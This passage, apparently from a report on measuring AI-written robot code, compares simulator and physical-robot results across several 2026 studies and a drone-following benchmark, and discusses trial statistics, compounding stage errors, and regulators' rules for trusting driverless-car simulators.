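| 400 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Twenty trials is common in robotics papers. Margins of error are only approximate with so few trials, particularly when the success rate is near 0% or 100%.

An evaluator of AI-written code must also decide how to divide the trials among programs. The table applies to one frozen program. Measuring how well a *model* does on average means accounting for differences among the programs it writes on different attempts, which may differ a lot. Suppose the programs' true success rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the evaluator can run 40 robot trials.

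| How the 40 trials are divided | Standard error for the model's average |
|---|---|
| 1 program, 40 trials | 26 points |
| 5 programs, 8 trials each | 13 points |
| 20 programs, 2 trials each | 9 points |
| 40 programs, 1 trial each | 8 points |

Running a single program forty times on the robot measures that program well but gives little information about the model that wrote it. Running many programs once each gives the best estimate of the model's average performance, but an evaluator then can't tell whether a failure came from bad luck or a bad program. Running each program twice makes the average only slightly less precise and gives some idea of which it was. The evaluator can also use the simulator to choose programs, because it is easy to run every program there hundreds of times first and then pick some with high, middling and low simulated scores for the robot trials. The evaluator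 then has to weight the results by how often the model writes each kind of program, or the average will be wrong.

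## AI-written programs tested both in simulation and on robots

A few projects, all from 2026, have run AI-written robot code both in a simulator and on a robot. They differ in how much they kept the same between the two tests. One kept the same model and the same functions its programs could call. Others kept only the method of developing the code, or only the general kind of task. An evaluator can attribute a difference in scores to the simulator only if everything else matches.

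### Errors from real vision software

CaP-Bench, the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, tests models on seven simulated tasks in eight versions, called tiers. In the four single-turn tiers, the model writes one program and can't repair it.

| Tier | How the program finds objects | Functions it can call |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Exact positions from the simulator | Whole steps of a task |
| S2 | Vision software | Whole steps of a task |
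| S3 | Vision software | Low-level parts, with examples of their use |
| S4 | Vision software | Low-level parts, without examples |

In the four multi-turn tiers, the model can write more code in response to what happened, and the simulator doesn't reset the scene between turns. M1 adds error messages and printed output to the conditions of S2. M2 also provides camera images, and M3 replaces those images with a written description of what has changed. M4 combines that description with the low-level functions of S3.

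Fu and colleagues label S1 "noiseless" and the other tiers "noisy". In the noisy tiers, the simulator draws colour and depth images, and the program has to find the objects in them with vision software that also works on a physical robot. One such tool, SAM 3, outlines whatever object the program names in words, and another, Molmo 2, points to it. The noise consists of these tools' mistakes, rather than random numbers added to the object positions. For example, SAM 3 might outline two touching cubes as one and place the centre of the "cube" between them.

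Such a mistake is systematic, because it will probably recur if the robot takes another image from the same place. This makes the noisy tiers a better imitation of a real robot's vision than exact positions with a random centimetre of error added. But an evaluator can't increase or decrease the errors to see how much a program tolerates. The tools may also make different mistakes on drawn images than on photographs.

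S1 and S2 differ only in how the program finds objects, so the drop in score between them measures the effect of vision errors. Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1.

### Lifting and stacking cubes

Fu and colleagues also used the simulator to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model wrote programs for three tasks, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to favour the kinds of program that worked. The training took place in S1. In S2, a vision error can make a correct program fail, so training there would sometimes have penalised good code.

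Fu and colleagues tested the trained model in S2 and on a Franka robot arm. They also tested the untrained model and programs written by human experts.

| Task | Who wrote the code | Simulator (100 trials) | Robot (25 trials) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | Human experts | 93% | 92% | −1 |
| Lift a cube | Trained model | 80% | 84% | +4 |
| Lift a cube | Untrained model | 25% | 24% | −1 |
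| Stack two cubes | Human experts | 73% | 84% | +11 |
| Stack two cubes | Trained model | 44% | 76% | +32 |
| Stack two cubes | Untrained model | 4% | 12% | +8 |

On both tasks, the simulator ranked the experts, the trained model and the untrained model in the same order as the robot tests. Random scores would match on both tasks about one time in 36. The correlation across the six pairs of simulated and physical scores is 0.94, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.5 to 0.99. Even that interval is too narrow, because the six pairs come from only three sources of code and two similar tasks.

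The scores are much less reliable as forecasts of success rates. The signed bias is +9 points, so the simulated rates were somewhat too low on average. Most of that bias comes from the trained model's stacking programs, which succeeded in 44% of simulated trials and 76% of robot trials. The standard error of that difference is about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, though chance could easily explain each of the other five differences.

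The simulated stacking results would also have misled an evaluator who used the human experts as a baseline. In simulation, the trained model scored 29 points below the experts. On the robot, the experts' code succeeded in 21 of 25 trials and the model's in 19, a difference too small to show that either was better.

Real cubes could be easier to stack than simulated ones because the vision software locates them more accurately, because they slip less in the gripper, or because the robot trials started from easier positions. Running the trained model's stacking programs in S1, with exact positions, would help separate these causes. If they succeeded about 76% of the time, the simulated images would be the likely cause. If the success rate stayed at 44%, the likely cause would be the contact physics or the starting positions.

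The model learned by trial and error in the simulator, so it could have picked up behaviors that work only there, as the policies that slid along walls did. The robot results show no sign of this, probably because the model's programs call the same vision and motion tools in both settings, and those tools handle most of what depends on physics. Fu and colleagues argue that skill in combining the tools is what transfers to the robot.

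This is good evidence that simulation can rank code for moving rigid objects with shared tools. It is much weaker evidence about code that processes its own sensor readings or about tasks that need precise contact. CaP-Bench includes a peg-in-hole task, but the robot trials of the trained model covered only the two cube tasks.

### The charger that the robot couldn't pick up

Plugging a charger into a socket needs more precision. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) compares six ways for a coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5, to develop a program for this task on a two-armed robot. During development, people could reset the scene at most ten times. Each way produced one final program, which then ran unchanged in 30 trials on the robot.

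| Where the agent developed the program | Help from people | Robot successes | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Written advice on request | 18 of 30 | 5.9 hours |
| Robot | Advice and videos of human hands on request | 22 of 30 | 3.8 hours |
| Robot | Advice and robot demonstrations on request | 26 of 30 | 3.7 hours |
| Robot | Advice and robot demonstrations at the start | 16 of 30 | 7.2 hours |
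| Simulator, then transferred to the robot | Robot demonstrations at the start | 0 of 30 | 3.5 hours |
| Robot, with a simulator available | Advice and robot demonstrations on request | 30 of 30 | 2.6 hours |

For a robot demonstration, a person moved the robot's arms through the task by hand while the system recorded video and joint positions.

The program that failed every time came from an agent that built a simulation of the workspace and refined its code there for ten rounds, running four copies in parallel. On the robot, the program couldn't pick up the plug, so it never got as far as the socket.

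The probable cause is a difference between the simulated and real cameras. The robot's depth cameras can't measure objects that are very close, and two of its three cameras are on its wrists, so depth readings can disappear as a gripper approaches the plug. The simulated cameras had no such blind zone and produced cleaner images, so the agent had tuned its grasping code to readings that the real cameras couldn't provide.

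*ACE-CaP-0* describes the failure as consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it. An evaluator could test it by deleting close-range readings in the simulator and rerunning the same program. If the program failed to grasp the plug there too, the explanation would be much stronger. Adding random noise to the depth readings probably wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the program would still have had a depth value to use.

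The program that failed all 30 times could still succeed up to about 10% of the time (the 95% upper limit), because a program with a 10% success rate would fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time. By the same reasoning, 30 successes out of 30 put the best program's success rate at roughly 90% or more.

These limits apply to individual programs, and with only one development run for each method, nobody knows how much a second run would differ. Another agent working only in the simulator might happen to measure the plug's position from further away and avoid the blind zone. The advantage of having a simulator during robot work is also uncertain, because if the programs with 26 and 30 successes were equally good, all four failures would still come from just one of them about 11% of the time.

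The comparison between 0 and 26 successes also exaggerates the effect of working in the simulator, because the agents received their demonstrations differently. The agent that worked in the simulator got them all at the start. A fairer comparison is with the agent that worked on the robot and also got all its demonstrations at the start, whose program had 16 successes. *ACE-CaP-0* gives no simulated success rate for the failed program, so readers can't calculate its sim-to-real gap.

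The Opus 5.5 program that failed to transfer depended on readings the robot didn't have. After 2.6 hours of development with access to the robot, the same model wrote a program that plugged in the charger every time. The failed transfer was therefore very poor evidence about what the model could get working, and an evaluator who had seen only that program might have wrongly concluded that Opus 5.5 can't write code for the task.

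In the successful run, the agent could use simulation to answer narrow questions, such as whether a path to the plug avoids an obstacle, and then check the answer on the robot. With the same method, Opus 5.5 produced programs for seven other tasks, including removing a bottle cap and packing shoes into a box. These programs succeeded in 191 of 210 robot trials. The least reliable one, for packing bread, succeeded in 25 of 30. People helped with demonstrations and resets, so these results show what the model can do with a physical robot and human help.

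### What five robot trials can change

Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*, found a similar effect on three other tasks: putting plates into a container, folding a towel, and showing objects' barcodes to a scanner before putting them away. Their coding agent, Claude Fable 5.1, first builds a rough simulator from a photograph of the workspace. It then sets itself tasks in the simulator and develops a toolbox consisting of a file of robot functions and a file of notes on how to use them.

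Next, the agent gets five trials on the robot, which take about 10 minutes of robot time per task. After each trial, it replays the same program in the simulator and corrects the simulator until the replay reproduces the behaviour that mattered on the robot. It then tries several possible repairs in the simulator and takes the most promising one to the next trial. After the fifth trial, the toolbox no longer changes, but the model uses it to write a new program for every test.

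| How the agent developed the code | Plates | Towel | Barcodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 30 |
| Five robot trials only | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 30 |
| Simulator and five robot trials (SimEX) | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 26 of 30 |

The code developed in simulation almost never worked on the robot at first, but it gave the agent a toolbox that it could fix quickly. Ten minutes per task with the robot was enough to change the result completely, so the 2 successes out of 30 would badly mislead someone worried about what a model could get working.

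The second row is a weaker result than it looks because Hu and colleagues adapted ENPIRE, an existing method designed for long series of robot trials, and limited it to five trials. The charger results show that development on the robot alone can work much better with more time and human demonstrations.

### A second simulator in place of the robot

Hu and colleagues also replaced the robot with a second simulator, which had different physics, contact calculations and image rendering. The agent couldn't inspect this simulator's code. They ran each method's full development process five times for each task. Each run included five trials in the second simulator if the method called for them.

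The tasks in the second simulator and on the robot weren't identical, but some are close. The next table compares moving any three of four plates in the simulator with moving all four on the robot. It also compares folding a towel in half from two awkward starting positions in the simulator with a half fold on the robot, and includes scanning two objects in both.

| Method | Plates: second simulator / robot | Towel: second simulator / robot | Barcodes: second simulator / robot |
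|---|---|---|---|
| Program written without any development | 0% / 0% | 16% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Five trials only | 24% / 20% | 20% / 10% | 0% / 0% |
| First simulator only | 0% / 0% | 26% / 20% | 4% / 0% |
| Written tips from the first simulator, then five trials | 0% / 20% | 28% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| SimEX | 92% / 100% | 38% / 80% | 66% / 80% |

Each robot score comes from 10 trials. The scores from the second simulator come from 25 trials for plates and 50 for the other tasks.

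The correlation over the 15 pairs is 0.89, but it drops to 0.44 without SimEX. So the second simulator's results separated the one method that worked well on the robot from the rest, but poorly predicted the ranking of the methods that mostly failed. Ten robot trials are too few to establish that ranking anyway, since the difference between 0% and 20% is only two successes.

The third row is the most useful for an evaluator who has no robot. Code developed only in the first simulator did badly in the second and no better on the robot, so results in the second simulator correctly predicted that the code wouldn't transfer. They didn't predict failure on every task. The same kind of toolbox succeeded in all 25 trials of moving a single plate when the container and plates had shifted a little, but failed all 25 trials of three tasks with several plates.

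These results also suggest a way to rehearse the whole process of getting code to work. An evaluator can have an agent develop code in one simulator, give it a few trials in another, and measure its success. Hu and colleagues did this with four models on the barcode tasks. SimEX's average success rate was 85% with Claude Fable 5.1, 82% with GPT-6 Astra, 77% with Claude Opus 5 and 67% with GPT-5.5. With Fable 5.1, the rate was 58% when the agent repaired its code after each trial without going back to the first simulator.

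Testing in a second simulator can underestimate how well a program works on the robot. SimEX folded the towel in half in only 38% of trials in the second simulator, but in 8 of 10 on the robot. Cloth is hard to simulate, and the awkward starting positions may also have made the simulated task harder. Such tests can also overestimate performance, because a simulated robot never breaks or overheats.

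### Models that keep making decisions

Two other projects kept the model involved while the robot worked, so their results don't show how well a frozen program would do.

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which one model writes tools and another uses them. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote most of the tools, such as a pick-and-place function that approaches an object, grasps it, moves it, puts it down and backs away. GPT-6 Astra or another model then chooses a tool, looks at the result and chooses the next one. The AI-written tool code is frozen, but the order of the steps isn't fixed in advance.

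Ge and colleagues measured how much it matters whether the model stays involved during a task, using five tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 28 of 50 trials when they chose what to do next after each tool call. When they instead inspected the scene and wrote a single program that used the same tools and ran without them, the programs succeeded in 12 of 50. A score achieved with the model involved can therefore greatly overestimate how well a program written in advance would do.

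That doesn't mean frozen programs are generally worse. The programs in this comparison had no full test runs before the runs that counted, while the ones for the charger and the other tasks in *ACE-CaP-0* went through hours of revision. Keeping the model involved also takes time. When Hu and colleagues had a model choose every movement in simulated barcode tasks, it spent about 40 minutes per run producing replies and completed none of 15 runs within the time limit. Writing a program with the finished toolbox took about 30 seconds.

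*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes Astra controlling robots directly in 12 simulated benchmarks and on eight physical robots. In most of the simulated tests, the model first studied demonstrations of the task and wrote itself notes and helper programs. It could also take up to ten times the benchmark's normal number of steps.

Both projects tested Astra on RoboDojo, and the benchmark's team had also published scores for Astra. The next table shows how often Astra succeeded at the same simulated tasks in different set-ups.

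| How Astra controlled the robot | Trials per task | Pour liquid | Pour balls | Fold clothes | Swap blocks | Stack blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo team's own tools | 50 | 8% | 4% | 72% | 0% | 88% |
| Choosing each hand movement | 5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Program written in advance | 5 | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Choosing a tool after each result | 5 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
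| Demonstrations and up to ten times the steps | 5 | 60% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Five trials are too few for small differences to mean much, but some differences are large. Success ranges from 0% to 80% at folding clothes and from 0% to 100% at swapping blocks. Some tools also include knowledge of the task. For example, the block-swapping tools contain a procedure for placing a block on a pad, so the model has less to plan.

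If an evaluator tests a model with one set of tools in simulation and another on the robot, a 50-point gap between the two scores could come entirely from the tools. The evaluator might then spend weeks improving how the simulator models friction without narrowing the gap.

### Folding clothes and inserting plugs

Both projects also tested Astra on physical robots, but neither used the same robots, objects and rules for success as in the simulated tasks. These are the closest comparisons between simulated and physical results.

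| Project | Task | Simulator | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Fold clothes | 0 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| Ge and colleagues | Pour balls (simulator) or blocks (robot) | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | Stack blocks | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Same study | Fold clothes | 4 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Same study | Plug in a charger (simulator) or a plug (robot) | 5 of 5 | 0 of 11 |

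Block stacking went well in every setting. Across five of the physical robots, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 trials that involved picking up and placing rigid objects. The results in the other rows need more careful interpretation.

Ge and colleagues' simulated folding score would have been a very poor predictor of their robot score. The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that simulated cloth is harder to fold than real cloth, because the two tests used different garments and different ways of judging success. RoboDojo's automatic check scored the simulated trials, and an operator scored the robot trials.

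The simulation logs show that in most of Astra's failed attempts, it chose to grip the shirt at the very tip of the sleeve, where the fingers closed on nothing. A person who used the same folding tool but chose the gripping points succeeded in 4 of 5 trials, so the tool code worked and the weak part was Astra's choice of where to grip. Running Astra on the robot with a real version of the simulated shirt, and judging the simulated and real attempts by the same rule, would show whether it makes the same mistake there.

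Plug insertion, by contrast, did worse on robots than in simulation, with 5 successes in 5 simulated attempts and none in 11 attempts on three different robot arms. But the conditions also differed. In simulation, Astra had ten demonstrations and up to ten times the normal number of steps, while on the robots it had no demonstrations and limited time. In RoboDojo's own simulated test, which allowed only the normal number of steps, Astra never plugged in the charger. That agrees with the robot results, so the gap may come mostly from the more generous conditions and not from the simulator's physics. With only 11 robot attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 24%.

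In simulation, the extra steps raised Astra's success rate across all 42 RoboDojo tasks from 28% to 82%, because the model could detect a mistake and try again. Another attempt isn't always possible on a physical robot. When the first insertion failed on one arm, the plug typically hit the socket and the robot stopped to protect itself. On another arm, two of the three attempts ended with a collision fault that the model couldn't clear.

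Long trials also strain the hardware. A finger joint on one robot hand reached 62 °C after repeated attempts to grasp an object, and a wheeled robot's torso overheated, ending both of its attempts to collect flowers. A simulated score that depends on many retries predicts real performance well only if the robot can fail repeatedly without stopping, breaking something or running out of time. Evaluators can account for this by ending a simulated trial whenever the force on the arm exceeds the real robot's safety limit, and by counting the model's processing time.

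The study includes one small test of AI-written code on a physical robot, a pair of five-fingered hands. Grasping code that Astra wrote itself failed in all three trials. With grasping scripts that people had written, Astra picked up a toy in all three. Astra then decided when and where to grasp, while the scripts controlled how the fingers closed. A low score on hardware can come from a single missing function, and a user who can find or write that function will get much better results.

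The plug results should be compared with the same caution, because the models, plugs and robots were all different. Astra's 11 failures came when it controlled the arms directly, without demonstrations. Opus 5.5's program, developed on the robot with demonstrations, plugged in a charger 30 times out of 30. This doesn't show that written code is better than direct control, but it does show that AI-written robot code could plug in a charger in 2026. An evaluator would not have expected that from Astra's robot trials or from the failed transfer from simulation.

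## From sub-task scores to a complete drone flight

Stacking cubes and plugging in a charger are single jobs, but a drone that has to find someone in an office needs a map, an estimate of its own position, a route, and ways to recognise the person and keep up with them. A failure in any of these can ruin the flight. Evaluators can test each ability separately and then try to forecast the whole mission from the scores. In 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models, built a benchmark of this kind called Drone-Bench (unrelated to Holder's DroneBench, described earlier). The best model then had to fly the whole mission on a real drone.

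### The five sub-tasks and the baseline

Anthropic and Andon Labs chose a mission in which a four-rotor drone finds a particular person in an office and follows them. This ability could serve search and rescue as well as abusive surveillance. Andon Labs split the mission into five sub-tasks and had models write the code for each.

| Sub-task | What the code works from | What the code has to do |
|---|---|---|
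| Reconstruct | Videos of the office | Build a 3D model and slice it into a 2D map of obstacles |
| Localize | The drone's current view, and video frames taken from known positions and angles | Find the drone's place on the map |
| Navigate | The map, and repeated position estimates from Localize | Plan a route between rooms and fly it |
| Detect | The drone's video, and a reference photo of the person's face | Draw a box around the person in each frame |
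| Follow | The boxes from Detect | Keep the person in the centre of the view and at a steady distance |

In the software versions of these sub-tasks, the injected noise is in Navigate, where the drone doesn't move exactly as the program commands. If the drone flew 5% too far on every leg, a program that only added up its own commands would be wrong about the drone's position by half a metre after 10 metres. The program therefore has to keep calling Localize during the flight and correct its course. In the other sub-tasks, errors can come from the images, because two corridors may look alike or a person may turn away from the camera.

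AI experts at Andon Labs who were not full-time roboticists wrote the baseline algorithms with coding agents. The baseline therefore represents a reasonable effort with modern tools, not the best that people and AI could do together. It is still more useful than an arbitrary pass mark, because the team also combined its five algorithms and demonstrated a complete mission on the real drone.

Anthropic and Andon Labs infer that a model that matches the baseline on all five sub-tasks could carry out the mission at least as well as Andon's team did. This doesn't quite follow, because the team's algorithms work together, but another set with equally good scores might make different mistakes, including some that the next stage can't handle.

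### Best runs and average runs

Andon Labs tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had no access to the benchmark, so it is less likely to have tuned its models to the tasks. Newer models generally got further on every sub-task. Models did best at Detect and Follow, and worst at Reconstruct and Localize.

Fable 5 had the best results. It passed the baseline on every sub-task except Reconstruct, where the highest score was about 47% of the baseline. That figure compares the quality of two results, so an evaluator can't treat it as the chance of a successful mission. A map that scores 47% might still show every doorway, or it might be useless for flying.

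These results also come from the best of ten simulated runs. On average, Fable 5 reached the baseline in only three of the five sub-tasks. Average performance trailed best performance by about six months, so Fable 5's average run in mid-2026 was roughly as good as the best runs of earlier models at the start of the year.

The difference between best and average runs matters much more for a chain of stages than for a single task. A model that meets the required standard in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten. With five such stages and ten runs of each, it would have an 87% chance of passing every stage at least once. But if each stage had a 30% chance of working on a given flight, independently of the others, all five would work on only about 1 flight in 400.

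A determined user might have better odds than that. If the runs differ because some of the model's programs are better than others, the user can keep the best one for each stage. The user can also make ten maps before takeoff and compare them with the office. Neither step helps if the variation comes from luck during the flight.

### The flight into a wall

When Fable 5 flew the whole mission on the real drone, it was noticeably better than the baseline at detecting and following the person, and it stayed closer to them than the reference algorithm did. But it couldn't get from one room to another by itself. Errors in its reconstruction of the office carried over into localization and navigation, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

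| Sub-task | Best simulated run | Physical flight |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | About 47% of baseline | Map errors |
| Localize | Passed | Map errors carried over |
| Navigate | Passed | Couldn't move between rooms |
| Detect | Passed | Better than baseline |
| Follow | Passed | Better than baseline |

The simulated scores correctly identified the weakest stage and the two strongest. But an evaluator who knew only that Fable 5 had passed Navigate would have expected it to get between rooms. To predict that it would fail, the evaluator also needed to know that Navigate depends on the map.

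The noise in the Navigate test made the drone's movements inexact, which had little to do with what went wrong. A program can correct inexact movements if its map is right. But if the map shows a doorway where there is a wall, following the route more accurately makes the drone more likely to hit the wall.

This evidence for testing sub-tasks separately is encouraging, but there isn't much of it. It comes from one model, so it can't show whether the simulator would rank several models correctly. Anthropic and Andon Labs describe the flight in words and video, without success rates from matched trials, so nobody can calculate a signed bias. They also note that the drone flew slowly, in one office with a limited number of people. At higher speeds, Localize would have less time to correct each error. Detect might do worse in a crowd, where more faces resemble the reference photo and people block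 the camera's view.

Fable 5 couldn't reach another room by itself, so its good results at detecting and following probably didn't include the difficulties its own navigation could have caused. For example, a drone that arrives facing the wrong way, or too close to a wall to turn easily, makes the next stage harder.

### Multiplying success rates

If five stages are independent and each works 90% of the time, the mission succeeds in

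0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59%

of flights. To succeed in 90% of flights, each stage would have to work about 98% of the time. A set of scores that all look good can therefore add up to an unreliable drone.

Real stages are rarely independent, and the rule that always holds is

mission success = success rate of stage 1 × success rate of stage 2 when stage 1 has worked × … × success rate of stage 5 when stages 1 to 4 have worked

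Five stages that each work on 90% of flights can give a mission success rate anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how their failures overlap. For example, dim lighting could spoil the map, the position estimate and the face detection on the same flight. The mission would succeed on 90% of flights if all five stages failed on the same 10%, but on only 50% if each stage failed on a different 10%.

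Retrying helps a great deal if the drone can detect a failure. With one independent retry per stage, each stage succeeds 99% of the time and the whole mission succeeds 95% of the time. But some actions are hard to repeat safely. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 2026) describes control software that never resends a movement command. If the drone has already moved and only its reply was lost, sending "forward" again would move it twice as far.

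Multiplying the scores also compounds their uncertainty. With 20 trials of each stage, a 90% success rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The product of five such rates has a standard error of about 10 points, even after 100 trials in total. Twenty complete missions would give a standard error of 11 points without assuming that the stages are independent. Complete missions take longer to run, but the extra time matters little in a simulator.

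### Errors that pass from one stage to the next

The range of 50% to 90% applies only if each stage still works 90% of the time when it receives the previous stage's real output. Testing a stage on correct inputs can't show whether it does. In Drone-Bench, Localize receives video frames with known camera positions. Fable 5 also passed Navigate even though it couldn't make a good map, which suggests that the Navigate test supplied a better one.

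An invented example shows how several acceptable errors can combine into a crash. A drone 30 cm wide has to fly through a doorway 80 cm wide, which leaves 25 cm on each side. The map places the doorway 12 cm from its true position, the position estimate is off by 10 cm, and the drone drifts 8 cm from its planned path. Each error alone would be harmless. If all three push the drone the same way, it is 30 cm off centre and hits the frame. If each error is independently as likely to push the drone left as right, this happens one time in four.

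Errors can also cancel out. If the whole map is shifted 30 cm to the left and Localize uses the same map, the drone's estimated position will shift by the same amount, and the route to the doorway will be correct. With a perfect position estimate from the simulator, the same map would send the drone into the door frame. So replacing an imperfect input with a correct one can occasionally make a stage look worse than it would be in a real mission.

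An error that is small enough for one stage may be too large for another. Fable 5 used the lines of grout between floor tiles to estimate the tilt of the simulated drone's camera to within four degrees. That is probably accurate enough to keep a person in view, but a program that used the same estimate to judge distances along the floor could be badly wrong. From a height of 1.5 m, a four-degree error would make a point 5 m away appear to be either 4.0 m or 6.7 m away, depending on the direction of the error.

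Average scores also don't show whether errors are scattered or consecutive. A detector that misses the person in 5% of frames misses a total of three seconds in a one-minute flight. If the missed frames are scattered, Follow can keep using the previous box. If they are consecutive, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 4 m before the next detection and may have left the room.

### Running each stage on real output

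To catch these problems, an evaluator should test each stage on the previous stage's output. The model's own Reconstruct code makes a map, its Localize code has to work with that map, and its Navigate code has to work with both. The evaluator should use maps from several runs, including typical and poor ones, because a chain that starts from the best of ten maps shows only what happens when mapping goes well.

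Running the whole mission end to end in this way, with each stage continuing from the last, shows how often the code succeeds but not always why it fails. The cause is easy to find in a simulator, which can replace any stage's output with the correct answer. The figures below are invented.

| What the evaluator corrects | Missions that succeed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Position estimates only | 20% |
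| Map only | 60% |
| Map and position estimates | 70% |

Here the map causes most of the failures. Correcting the position estimates alone barely helps, because errors in the map can still route the drone through a wall. Even with both the map and the position estimates corrected, 30% of missions fail, so the evaluator should look for other problems in the last three stages.

The same method would work on the real drone. Anthropic and Andon Labs call reconstruction "the missing piece" and expect complete missions to be within reach once a model can do it. They could test this by giving Fable 5's other programs the baseline algorithm's map and flying the mission again. If the drone then moved between rooms reliably, their explanation would be much better supported. If it still hit walls, Localize or Navigate would have a problem that the separate tests had missed.

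Separate sub-task tests are still worth running. If no model can make a usable map, every model fails the complete mission, and the end-to-end score can't show which ones are improving. Drone-Bench's sub-task scores showed years of progress that end-to-end scores would have missed. Anthropic and Andon Labs also argue that tracking sub-tasks makes surprises less likely, because gradual progress on them would come before a sudden jump in complete missions.

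But the last sub-task can also improve suddenly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By 21 September, Bloj (2026) had reported in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that it was the first model to pass Drone-Bench, beating the AI-assisted human baseline on all five sub-tasks. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, highlights 3D modelling in OpenAI's demonstrations, which fits with Astra's success at Reconstruct. Other robot skills have also improved suddenly. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leading system's odds within three months.

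Astra's result removes the obstacle that stopped Fable 5, so a complete autonomous mission in this office is probably now possible. The mission's reliability would depend on Astra's average runs as well as its best ones, and on how well Astra's later stages work with its own maps.

Success in one office would also be weak evidence that a model can map other buildings. Andon Labs has a broader test of a related skill. According to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, agents in that test examine about 20 photographs of each of 50 apartments and draw floor plans. The score is based on which rooms there are, how they connect and their relative sizes. A good score would show that a model understands the layout of many homes, but a drone also needs distances in metres, and a plan with every room in the right place could still put a doorway 30 cm too far to the left.

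### Whether the drone needs a map first

One objection to Drone-Bench is that its five stages impose too much structure. A person looking for someone in an unfamiliar office starts walking, avoids obstacles along the way and builds a mental map as they go, rather than mapping the building first. If a model could do the same, a low score on Reconstruct would underestimate what it could get working.

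Andon Labs replied that the alternative was to let the model choose each movement, such as "go forward 3 m" or "rotate 25 degrees". The team found that models were very bad at this and that it made the drone far too slow to follow anyone.

Astra's success at controlling robot arms directly has weakened the second part of that reply, though it doesn't show that the model would control a drone equally well. The first part still holds, because Astra is slow to choose each movement.

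Gorpynich's experiment gives some idea of the delay in flight. Claude used commands such as "forward 50" to fly a Ryze Tello, a $100 drone with a forward camera and a height sensor but no obstacle sensors. It had to go through a doorway and find a picture on a wall without a floor plan. Downing (2026) reports in *Dev let Claude fly a $100 sensorless drone with no floor plan* that each step took 9 seconds, including 5.6 seconds for Claude to think. The picture was stationary, but a person walking at 1.4 m/s would cover more than 12 m during one step.

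A model could also write a program that explores, avoids obstacles and builds its map during the flight. Robots have long used software that maps a place while tracking their position in it. With such a program, the building wouldn't need to be mapped first, and the drone wouldn't have to wait for the model to choose every movement. Andon Labs' reply doesn't address this option.

Following someone may not require a map. TechSpot's *Watch this autonomous drone chase a person through a forest without GPS* (2026) describes a 44-second video from a Purdue University laboratory, in which a drone without GPS or a map weaves between trees to keep up with a person. The video shows that mapping isn't necessary for every part of the mission, but one short video can't show how often the drone succeeds, and keeping up with someone in view is easier than finding someone in another room.

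Reconstruct is necessary only for the plan Anthropic and Andon Labs chose, though they call all five sub-tasks necessary. A fairer test of what a model could get working would state the mission, supply the drone's controls and let the model choose the design. The model might make a map first, explore as it goes, or decide which room to search next and leave the flying and following to fast code. Evaluators could then score the complete mission and keep the five separate tests for diagnosing failures in programs that use those stages.

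## How car regulators and engineers decide whether to trust a simulator

Carmakers also use software tests to predict how a machine will behave, and a wrong prediction can kill people. A company that wants to sell a driverless car has to show that it is safe before it goes on public roads, and much of the evidence comes from simulation. Regulators have therefore written rules on when to accept that evidence. They use a credibility assessment, which is a documented check that a simulator is accurate enough for one stated purpose.

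### Why driverless cars depend on simulation

Road testing alone would take too long. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its car causes fewer than one serious crash per 10 million km. Its cars would have to drive about 30 million km without a serious crash, because a car that averages one per 10 million km still has a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving that far without one. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h around the clock would need 250 days, and a major software change could mean starting again.

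Most of those kilometres would also be uneventful. Ničković (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, calls exhaustive real-world testing costly, impractical and dangerous, and describes the usual alternative, scenario-based testing. Engineers start with a difficult situation, such as a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing in front of a turning car. They write it in a formal language that software can read, give each detail a range (say, 1 to 5 seconds of hesitation), and pick exact values for each test. They can run thousands of these tests in a simulator and repeat a few on a test track.

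To estimate a crash rate from simulated tests of difficult situations, a company has to know how often each situation occurs on real roads, and the simulator has to accurately reproduce what the car would do in it.

### The rules in late 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations sets the UN's vehicle rules. In 2022, a working party sent the forum its guidelines for testing automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2022), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The NATM combines tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. All of them use scenarios that suit the car's operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather it is designed for.

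In June 2026, the forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, and must keep monitoring their cars after launch. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, while the parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States.

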